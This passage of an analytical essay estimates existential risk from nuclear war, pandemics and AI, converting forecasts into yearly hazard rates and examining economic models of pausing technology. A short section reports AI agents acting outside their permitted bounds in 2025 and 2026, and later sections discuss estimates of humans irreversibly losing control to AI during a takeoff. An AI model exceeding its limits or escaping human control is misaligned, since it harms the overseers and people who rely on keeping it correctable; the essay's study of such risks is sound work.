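This count of near misses is certainly too low. Conn (2016), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, calls a similar timeline "likely very incomplete" because it relies on what the United States has declassified. But the undercount matters less than how close the incidents came to war. If 60 incidents have passed without war, a rule of thumb from Laplace puts the chance that the next one leads to war at 1 in 62. At about 0.8 incidents a year, that comes to 1.3% a year. If there were 600 incidents, they would be ten times as frequent but each would be about a tenth as dangerous, so the annual chance would be about 1.4%. Newly discovered near misses should raise the estimate only if they came closer to war than the ones already known.

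Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to measure how close false alarms come to causing nuclear war by dividing the path to war into steps. In the American system, an alarm from one type of sensor prompts a first conference of operators. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they hold a threat assessment. If they are highly confident of an attack, the president must decide whether to launch, possibly within half an hour, or almost at once if the missile seems to come from a nearby submarine. Past causes of false alarms include weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time. The model combines the frequency of false alarms with the chance of passing each later step. It uses American data from 1977 to 1983, when, according to Vice, there were between 43 and 255 false alarms a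 year.

The steps in such a model depend on one another, since leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) advises analysts to build these dependencies into any assessment. Barrett and colleagues do so in part, by treating crises separately from calm periods.

CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, lists the yearly rates from several such studies. The last column below shows what each rate would imply over a three-century reflection if it stayed constant.

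| Estimate | Yearly chance | Chance of at least one war in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Hellman, war arising from a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 6% to 78% |
| Barrett and colleagues, inadvertent US–Russian war | 0.001% to 7% | 0.3% to near certainty |
| Carl Lundgren, nuclear war over the previous 66 years | over 1% | over 95% |

The top of Barrett and colleagues' range is 7,000 times the bottom. Hellman, an engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, argues that even a rough estimate is useful because the possible rates are so far apart. A rate of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable, but at 1% a year a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war. This is a fair defence of rough estimates, and most of these estimates are much nearer 1% than 1 in 100 million.

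Estimating the existential risk from nuclear war also requires knowing what share of nuclear wars would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, which we can't estimate from history. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a share of one in a thousand would add 1 in 100,000 a year to the hazard rate, and a 10,000-year reflection would have a 90% chance of surviving this danger. A share of one in ten would add 1 in 1,000 a year, and the reflection would almost certainly fail.

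### Epidemics

The worst epidemics have killed a third or more of a region's population. *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related Behaviors* cites estimates that the Black Death killed 30% to 60% of Europe's population, and that the diseases introduced to the Americas after Columbus arrived killed 90% of the Indigenous population.

How often large epidemics occur depends heavily on how they are defined. *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* finds an average of three recorded pandemics per century, with the rate rising from two to four in the past 300 years. *Post-COVID-19* (2024) counts only those that killed at least a million people a year. By that measure, a major pandemic occurred every 348 years on average until 1855, and every 33 years since.

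Part of the tenfold increase is probably an illusion. If all of it were real, it would be a serious warning for anyone planning to wait centuries. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* draws on 5,338 epidemic records from a compendium of Chinese sources, and only 247 of the records date from before the Ming dynasty began in 1368. Better record-keeping may explain some of the later increase, according to the study. A threshold of a million deaths is also easier to reach when there are many more people to infect.

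The record of influenza pandemics is clearer, but their rate is still uncertain. Hill, Tildesley and House (2017) examined the gaps between influenza pandemics since 1700 in *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence*. Under eight of nine sets of assumptions, the data favoured a model in which the chance of a new pandemic depends on how long ago the last one was. Their predictions for the number of pandemics between 2010 and 2110 still varied widely.

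The bounds on natural extinction risk partly apply to natural diseases, because our ancestors faced them too. Modern travel may have raised the risk by spreading infections that once stayed local. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could pose a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction only if modern conditions had multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on the tightest bound. The bounds don't apply to engineered pathogens, which no earlier generation faced.

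### AI agents outside their limits

AI has the shortest record. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, acted outside their permitted bounds on several occasions. People can now study actual cases instead of having to argue about whether capable systems would do this.

These cases don't give a base rate for existential catastrophe. None of them was one, and nobody knows exactly how many agents were running, for how long, or with what opportunity to misbehave. Some tests deliberately look for bad behaviour and can exaggerate how common it is in ordinary use, while unnoticed incidents lead to underestimates. The systems also change within months, so a rate measured one year may not apply to the next year's models.

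Analysts can count nuclear false alarms and reason about the steps that would follow one. They have less to go on with AI. There is some evidence about the first step, an agent exceeding its limits, but no historical data on how often such an agent would then escape correction and gain power that people could never take back.

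## What forecasters and specialists estimate

The historical record puts a fairly tight limit on the risk of natural extinction and a very loose one on the risk of nuclear war. It offers almost no evidence about engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so researchers have had to ask people for their judgement. The best-known estimates come from one philosopher's book, a forecasting tournament and a handful of surveys. They differ enormously, mostly about AI, which is also the danger that humanity could in principle postpone while it reflects.

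### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He gave one in ten to AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, which is more than half of the total. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he recalled his other main figures as one in 30 for pandemics and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), by MichaelA, lists his other estimates, including one in 1,000 for other environmental damage, one in 50 for a group of dangers that includes nanotechnology, lasting dystopia and radical scientific experiments, and one in 30 for human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. Ord's figures make the last two categories together about fifty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, but it is hard to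 see what evidence could support an estimate for dangers no one has thought of.

The one-in-six estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, but people sometimes cite it as the chance of extinction alone. For example, the Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) gives it as the probability of human extinction.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA thought even that sounded too confident, and suspected some estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Even an error of a factor of three matters greatly over a long reflection. A risk of one in six per century, spread evenly, is about 0.18% a year. A third of that rate would give humanity a 54% chance of lasting a thousand years, and three times that rate would give it less than a 1% chance.

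In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord called the present the most dangerous period humanity will ever face, so he expects later centuries to be safer if humanity gets through this one.

In the 2024 talk Ord gave no new numbers because, he said, he had rounded the old ones to roughly the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far, but he did say which way each had moved. Climate risk was down because emissions were following a middling path and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they were expected to cause. Nuclear risk was up because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the largest private funder of work on nuclear peace had stopped funding it.

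Ord called the picture on pandemics and AI mixed. Vaccine makers had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. On AI, he found some comfort in the fact that language models are not inherently agents and are trained on a great deal of text about human values. Companies have since turned them into agents, which weakens the first reason for comfort. In his most recent statement, in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, and that he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence until society found a compelling case for lifting it.

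### The 2022 tournament

Ord's estimates are his own, but the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from a large group. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 specialists and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and for arguments that helped others.

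The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, breaks the forecasts down by cause. AI specialists gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave it 0.38%. The superforecasters put nuclear extinction at 0.074% and extinction by an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, which makes the nuclear risk about seven times as large. Ord, by contrast, thought pandemics were over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. This disagreement matters a good deal for deciding what a reflecting world should guard against first.

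The forecasters also disagreed about how a disaster would lead to extinction. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century, but expected only about one in 54 of those wars to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, the tournament's threshold for extinction. For AI disasters on that scale, the ratio was about one in six. Sceptics in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is a reasonable argument against extinction, but not against permanent disempowerment, which Ord's estimate includes and the tournament's did not.

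### AI researchers, and forecasts from 2026

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a broader question, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question set no date, so converting the answers into a yearly rate would require assuming a time frame.

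Estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. The same paper reports that when audience members were asked a similar question before a public event at Harvard, their median answer fell in the 40–60% range. It suggests that self-selection is part of the explanation. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* invited thousands of researchers to describe their worries in their own words, and most respondents wrote about more immediate social harms. Their responses don't show that they consider extinction unlikely, since a person can put its probability at 5% and still worry more about something else.

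*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent experts, because the models learned from much the same writing, which probably includes the estimates described here.

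The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts gave separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimate was 10% for an AI-caused catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause.

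The highest estimate covers a much shorter period. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) reports a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the "AI 2027" scenario. The example covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the group expects the takeoff to last a year and a half, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control during it.

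### The same estimates as yearly rates

The formula h = −ln(S)/T converts each estimate to a constant yearly rate, h, where S is one minus the stated chance and T is the number of years the estimate covers. For Ord's total, the rate is 0.182/100, or about 0.18% a year. The tournament's forecasts cover 78 years, from 2022 to 2100, and the 2026 panel's cover 74.

| Who, and when | Event | Stated chance | Yearly rate if spread evenly |
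|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years, any cause | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| | From unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.11% |
| | From engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| | From unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| | From other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| | From nuclear war, climate change or other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.001% each |
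| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100, any cause | 6% | 0.079% |
| | From AI | 3% | 0.039% |
| | From nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.007% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100, any cause | 1% | 0.013% |
| | From AI | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| | From nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.0009% |
| | From engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100, any cause, if AI advances rapidly | 15% | 0.22% |
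| | From AI, if it advances rapidly | 10% | 0.14% |
| | From AI, if it advances slowly | 2% | 0.027% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI, no date | 5% | None |
| AI Futures Project | Loss of control during an 18-month takeoff | 75% | 92%, while the takeoff lasts |

The rows measure different outcomes. The 2026 panel's 0.22% is for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, most of which would leave people able to rebuild and continue reflecting, so it does not imply a higher existential risk than Ord's 0.18%.

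The 92% in the last row means little as a yearly rate because humanity would go through the takeoff only once, so the total danger is a more useful comparison. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an area of 1.39 under the hazard curve. At the yearly rate that Ord's figures imply for all risks except AI, humanity would take about 1,800 years to accumulate the same area.

### What would remain without superintelligence

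Nuclear arsenals, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes are state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world remains exposed to them. The danger from superintelligence is mainly a step risk, which comes from the transition to building it, so delaying that transition would also delay most of the danger.

Engineered pandemics have features of both step risks and state risks. Inventing a new technique is a step, but once the technique exists, the danger lasts for as long as someone might use it. Ord observed in 2024 that each breakthrough in biotechnology soon comes within reach of people with less skill and simpler laboratories. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but as more people gain the ability, it becomes more likely that one of those few will have it. Over a reflection lasting centuries, engineered pandemics seem to be mostly a state risk, and one that may be rising.

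Subtracting AI's yearly rate from each total gives a first approximation of the risk that would remain. The last three columns are calculated on the assumption that this remainder never changes.

| Estimate | Yearly rate, all causes | Without AI | Survival over 300 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.18% | 0.077% | 79% | 46% | 0.05% |
| Tournament specialists | 0.079% | 0.040% | 89% | 67% | 2% |
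| Tournament superforecasters | 0.013% | 0.008% | 98% | 92% | 45% |

Removing AI would cut the yearly risk by 58% on Ord's figures, about half on the specialists' and 38% on the superforecasters'. That is a large reduction from one decision, but waiting 10,000 years would still not be safe on any of the three sets of estimates.

Subtracting AI risk from the totals is only approximate, because the specialists' 6% total is a median across every field, while their 3% for AI comes from AI specialists alone. Subtracting AI from the superforecasters' 1% total leaves 0.62%, but their forecasts for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09%. These figures can differ because the tournament asked for the total separately, and medians of separate questions need not add up. Some forecasters may also have allowed for unlisted causes. If the named causes are the only ones,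 the superforecasters' annual risk without AI falls to about 0.001%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to 89%.

Much of the remaining risk in Ord's estimates comes from his two catch-all categories. Several of the dangers in them, such as nanotechnology and radical experiments, would also come from taking a particular step, as with superintelligence. A world cautious enough to postpone superintelligence might postpone those steps too. If it avoided everything in both categories, the yearly risk would be about 0.037%, more than nine-tenths of it from engineered pandemics, and the world would have a 69% chance of lasting a thousand years. If it also eliminated the danger from engineered pandemics, it would have a 73% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

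Gan points out that AI carries state risk as well as step risk, which raises the remaining risk, because a model already in use has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. A pause in development stops the step risk but not the state risk. The 2026 panel's estimate of 2% under slow progress, about a fifth of its estimate under rapid progress, gives a rough idea of how large the state risk is. That figure is probably too high for a world that never builds superintelligence, because the slow-progress scenario runs only to 2030 and someone could build it in the seventy years after that.

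Great-power rivalry is the other consideration. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of the century's existential risk. That would be about 0.018% a year, about 18 times the existential risk he assigns to nuclear war itself. War and the fear of it make other dangers worse, as when states race to build a new weapon. Some of that tenth must come from rivalry making AI more dangerous, and that part would disappear if nobody built superintelligence. The rest would continue throughout a reflection unless the rivalry ended.

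Estimates of existential risk vary less for other causes than for AI. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* ends with its author's own guesses for 2100, which are 50% for AI and about 5% for all other causes together. For causes other than AI, Ord's estimate is about 7% over a century, the specialists' is about 3% by 2100, and the superforecasters' is 0.6%. These non-AI estimates span a factor of about twelve, compared with more than a hundred for the AI estimates. A twelvefold range is still far too wide for planning, but anyone who wants to know how risky it is to wait without superintelligence can set aside the disagreement about AI risk, which is the hardest to resolve.

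### Reasons to distrust the numbers

By about September 2025, some of the tournament's short-range questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well, but the typical individual did not beat a formula that assumed no change.

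A mistake about AI progress can explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk and the specialists' higher ones. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%, so the specialists' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the same technology. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions does not help decide who is right, because the institute found no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

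Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of argument, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments. They suspect that people felt freer to look for confirming evidence when the result was less likely to embarrass them. In a separate Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the questions whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

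Individual estimates also vary widely, which medians don't show. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that the tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

Nobody would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. This might mean that they had better judgement, but superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which offers no similar reward, the forecast on one question is a 0.3% chance of extinction before 2100, while forecasts on a related series of questions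 implied a 12% chance of losing over 95% of the population. Both numbers could be right only if nearly every collapse on that scale left survivors.

Estimates can depend more on how a question is worded than on what the respondent believes. A reader of the tournament report noticed that members of the public gave estimates a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, which is plausible, but it would have to be far weaker to be harmless. Wording affects experts too. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by an inability to control AI than to AI causing that outcome in any way, although the first is a case of the second and so cannot be more likely. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey,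 acknowledges this sensitivity in its *FAQ* and says that it keeps every version of the questions for that reason.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (2026) raises a statistical problem with any ranked list of threats. If every estimate contains a large random error, the threat at the top is probably there partly because its error was large and upward. In the essay's simulation, the top estimate was more than 50,000 times too high in the median case, although the author says the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The essay is right about the direction of the bias, but the size depends on how much random error one assumes in the original estimates, which is disputed.

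*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not use such forecasts. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why better data may not help. Extrapolating from deaths caused by today's AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but people are worried about later AI, which those deaths don't describe. Both make a persuasive case against presenting any single figure as a measurement. But anyone deciding whether humanity should wait has to assume some level of risk, and refusing to name one usually means assuming that it is close to zero.

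### A rate for the year 2500

None of these forecasts reaches the year 2500, and they differ on whether risk will rise or fall. The 2026 panel's forecasts for rapid progress imply an AI catastrophe rate of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% a year over the following 50 years. The tournament's superforecasters implied that the rate of extinction by AI would rise more than fourfold after 2050, but that the rate of extinction from all causes would stay at 0.014% a year from 2030 to 2100.

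Only one set of questions went beyond this century. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the specialists put it at 6% and 7%. The specialists' answers look like a step risk, with most of the danger over by 2100. The superforecasters' answers look more like a state risk that continues at about 0.02% a year through the 22nd century. This is weak evidence, because it depends on differences of one or two percentage points in a survey that only 23 specialists answered.

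The hazard rate in 2500 will depend on whether anyone has built superintelligence, who controls it, and whether defences against pathogens have advanced faster than the means of making them. Forecasters in 2022 and 2026 knew none of this, and extending a present rate over five centuries assumes that none of it will matter. The estimates are more useful for showing how far risk would have to fall. For a 95% chance of completing a three-century reflection, risk can average at most about 0.017% a year. Excluding risk from AI, the superforecasters' estimate is already below that limit, while the specialists' is more than twice the limit and Ord's is more than four times. For a 10,000-year reflection, the limit is 0.0005% a year, and even the lowest interpretation of the superforecasters' forecasts is more than double that.

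## Economic models: does standing still make the world safer?

A 10,000-year reflection may require a lower level of risk than today's. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that risk usually would not fall by itself if people stopped inventing dangerous things, because existing dangers would remain. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The December 2024 version of their paper is the easiest to follow because it builds up the model in stages.

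### Adding up risk by level of technology

In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level has its own dangers and protections, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and an ability to make vaccines quickly. Technology always advances, so humanity passes through every level once.

The chance of survival depends on the area under the hazard curve, which one would normally find by adding up the risk year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up level by level instead. The risk that humanity runs at a given level is the yearly hazard there times the number of years it stays. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard at that level and Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing, the total is

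X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Speed enters only through 1/Ȧ, so faster progress shortens the stay at each level and lowers the total. Suppose some stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.2% a year. Crossing it in 50 years means a 9.5% risk of catastrophe, and crossing it in 25 years means 4.9%. In the discussion beneath Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader compared this to running through the rain instead of walking.

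In this model, faster progress never lowers humanity's chance of surviving for ever. If the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough at high levels of technology, faster progress brings safety sooner, and otherwise catastrophe eventually happens at any pace. Faster progress may still bring more dangerous years sooner, so the people who live through them may reasonably feel that it has made things worse.

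Permanent stagnation is the extreme case of slow progress. If humanity stays at one level of development forever, any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century. If that century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

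### A freeze that ends

This result does not rule out a long reflection, because a long reflection is supposed to end. A halt of T years at an annual hazard of h adds hT to the area under the hazard curve and postpones the rest of the curve. It therefore multiplies the chance of long-run survival by e^(−hT). At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a 30-year halt would eliminate only 3% of that chance, but a 10,000-year halt would eliminate nearly all of it.

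This assumes that the hazard stays at today's level throughout the halt. One reader of the 2019 draft expected it to drop because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Working from Ord's estimates, the reader guessed that stopping growth would lower the risk to between 0.3% and 4% a century. Someone pointed out in reply that most of the risk in Ord's estimates comes from developments he expects later this century. If the hazard is now about 1% a century, and most of that comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, stopping growth might lower it only to about 0.8%.

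A freeze with a risk of 0.8% a century would have a 45% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The chance would be 74% at one end of the first reader's range and less than 2% at the other. So the safety of a freeze depends mostly on how much of today's risk comes from things people have already made. The reply seems right about nuclear weapons, but the risk from engineered pathogens might even rise during a freeze as existing techniques spread.

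### Why richer societies might be safer

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect advanced technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner, who decides at each moment how much consumption society should give up for safety. The planner might ban a risky production process or pay for pandemic detection. If technology allows consumption of A and the planner keeps a fraction x of it, the hazard is

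δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants. A larger α means that new technology adds more danger if policy stays the same, and a larger β means that sacrifices reduce danger more. The model requires β to be larger than α. In other words, a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent every gain from growth on safety could always lower the hazard.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, another holiday matters less and survival matters more, because they have better lives to lose. Eventually the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Economists have proposed a similar rise and fall for pollution, which they call a Kuznets curve. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of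 Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem consistent with the general pattern of societies putting more weight on safety as they grow richer.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, and the total area is still infinite. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. Their planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so the result does not require a far-sighted one.

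In their simulation, technology also grows at 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1%. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines slowly, eventually halving about every 170 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever, and jumping ten years ahead would add only about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

The same formulas give a rough comparison between freezing technology today and letting it grow under the planner's policy. The table shows the chance of getting through the reflection itself.

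| Length of reflection | Technology frozen today | Continued growth, best safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 86% |
| 300 years | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 66% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 65% |

Over a single century the freeze is slightly safer, because growth would carry the world over the peak of the curve during that time. The two are equally safe over about three centuries, and over longer periods freezing is far more dangerous. The exact crossing point means little, since the authors chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see. But anyone who only needs to survive for a short time has less reason to accept rising risk on the way to a peak. A reader makes a similar point in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, arguing that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. A society that froze before the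 peak and later resumed growth would still have the peak to cross.

The people who undertake a long reflection would presumably care more about the distant future than this planner does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that greater patience affects safety policy in much the same way as greater wealth. By their formulas, a frozen society that discounted the future at 0.1% a year instead of 2% would give up about half its potential consumption, and its hazard would fall from 0.1% to roughly 0.03% a year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would then be about 75%.

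### When only the dangerous technology speeds up

These results concern progress that speeds up or slows down on every front together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which the danger and the protection move separately. The hazard is A times x, where A is now a technology that adds danger, and x is a safety factor that shrinks with time whatever happens to A:

δ = A × x, with x = 1/(1 + t)²

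If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard falls quickly enough that the total area under its curve is 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A alone speeds up, growing as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the total area is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

If A instead stays at its starting level while x keeps improving, the area shrinks to 1 and the chance of survival rises to 37%. The numbers are arbitrary, but this is the basic case for a selective pause, which holds back the dangerous technology while protection improves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that promoting vaccine technology while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

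### Dangers that come from the experiment itself

A model built on step risks gives a different answer. In 2016 the Stanford economist Chad Jones compared technological progress to Russian roulette, in which each advance is another pull of the trigger. Ten advances that each carry a 1% risk create a total risk of 9.6%, whether they take ten years or a hundred, so moving through them faster doesn't make the world safer.

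In Jones's model, total risk depends on how many advances a society makes, not on how fast it makes them. A society that stops after four of the ten advances faces a total risk of 3.9% and avoids the risk from the other six. If γ is above 1, the model's planner permanently stops technological progress at some finite level, because further consumption is no longer worth the risk. Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI. According to *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay from January 2025, he found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI could also lengthen their lives.

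Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, the speed of progress raised to a power. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, as in Jones's model. If ζ is larger, running experiments together is more dangerous than running them in sequence, so slower progress is safer. With good safety policy, slowing down helps only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 at the settings of their simulation. This higher threshold depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring waste water for new pathogens, and does not apply to equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. They call this part of their model "in no sense a thorough study".

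The real world has both kinds of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest growth rate stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all" (December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). That is correct for a permanent growth rate, since zero growth forever would make catastrophe certain, but it does not settle whether a fifty-year pause is a good idea.

A temporary pause can improve the long-run odds if people use it to make the next step safer. Gan distinguishes this from slowing down, which spreads the same advances over more months and so adds state risk without removing any step risk. In Gan's scenario, an AI company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then repeats its original development path, with a delay of at most a year. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, because what the company learns also protects every later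 model. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Other dangers limit how long such a pause can last and still improve humanity's odds of survival. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI adds about 0.105 to the area under the hazard curve, and all other risks together add about 0.00077 a year. Even if a pause removed all the risk from AI, the other risks would cancel the gain after about 140 years. If the risk from AI is 75%, that would take about 1,800 years.

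### Is the danger temporary?

The case for growth depends on the time of perils hypothesis. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists seven reasons that Shulman gives for expecting risk to fall close to zero within a few centuries:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will defeat biological threats.
- Neutral countries will be able to withstand a nuclear winter.
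- Local production will let supply chains regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth.
- AI systems that share human goals will block those that don't.
- Advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as treaties against weapons of mass destruction that AI systems enforce for billions of years.

A reader of *The discount rate is not zero*, the essay Shulman was answering, thought that hostile AI systems alone might still pose a risk of 1% to 5% a century. The reply was that friendly systems would by then outnumber people by trillions to one and already control the available resources, leaving a newcomer no room to grow. It put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, roughly the chance of meeting an alien civilisation. The essay itself argues that the danger will persist, because old threats linger, new ones keep appearing,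 and dangerous tools become available to more people. It puts humanity's expected remaining lifespan at only 8,200 years. If the risk were the same every year, humanity would have about a 30% chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection.

All seven of Shulman's reasons depend on technology that does not yet exist or is not yet good enough. A world that froze technology today would lose all of them. A world that barred only superintelligence and space settlement could keep the first four, and might become very hard to destroy with a pathogen or a nuclear winter. It would still lack the AI enforcement Shulman relies on to prevent war, and it would need another way to enforce the ban.

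*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the hypothesis can justify placing a high value on reducing risk today only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The same two conditions determine whether a reflection can finish. The table shows the chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection if risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, Thorstad's illustrative figure, and then falls to the level shown.

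| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 24% | 58% | 63% |
| 5 centuries | 13% | 30% | 32% |
| 10 centuries | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| 20 centuries | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

Once the later risk is down to 0.1% a century, reducing it further hardly helps, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how long the dangerous period lasts.

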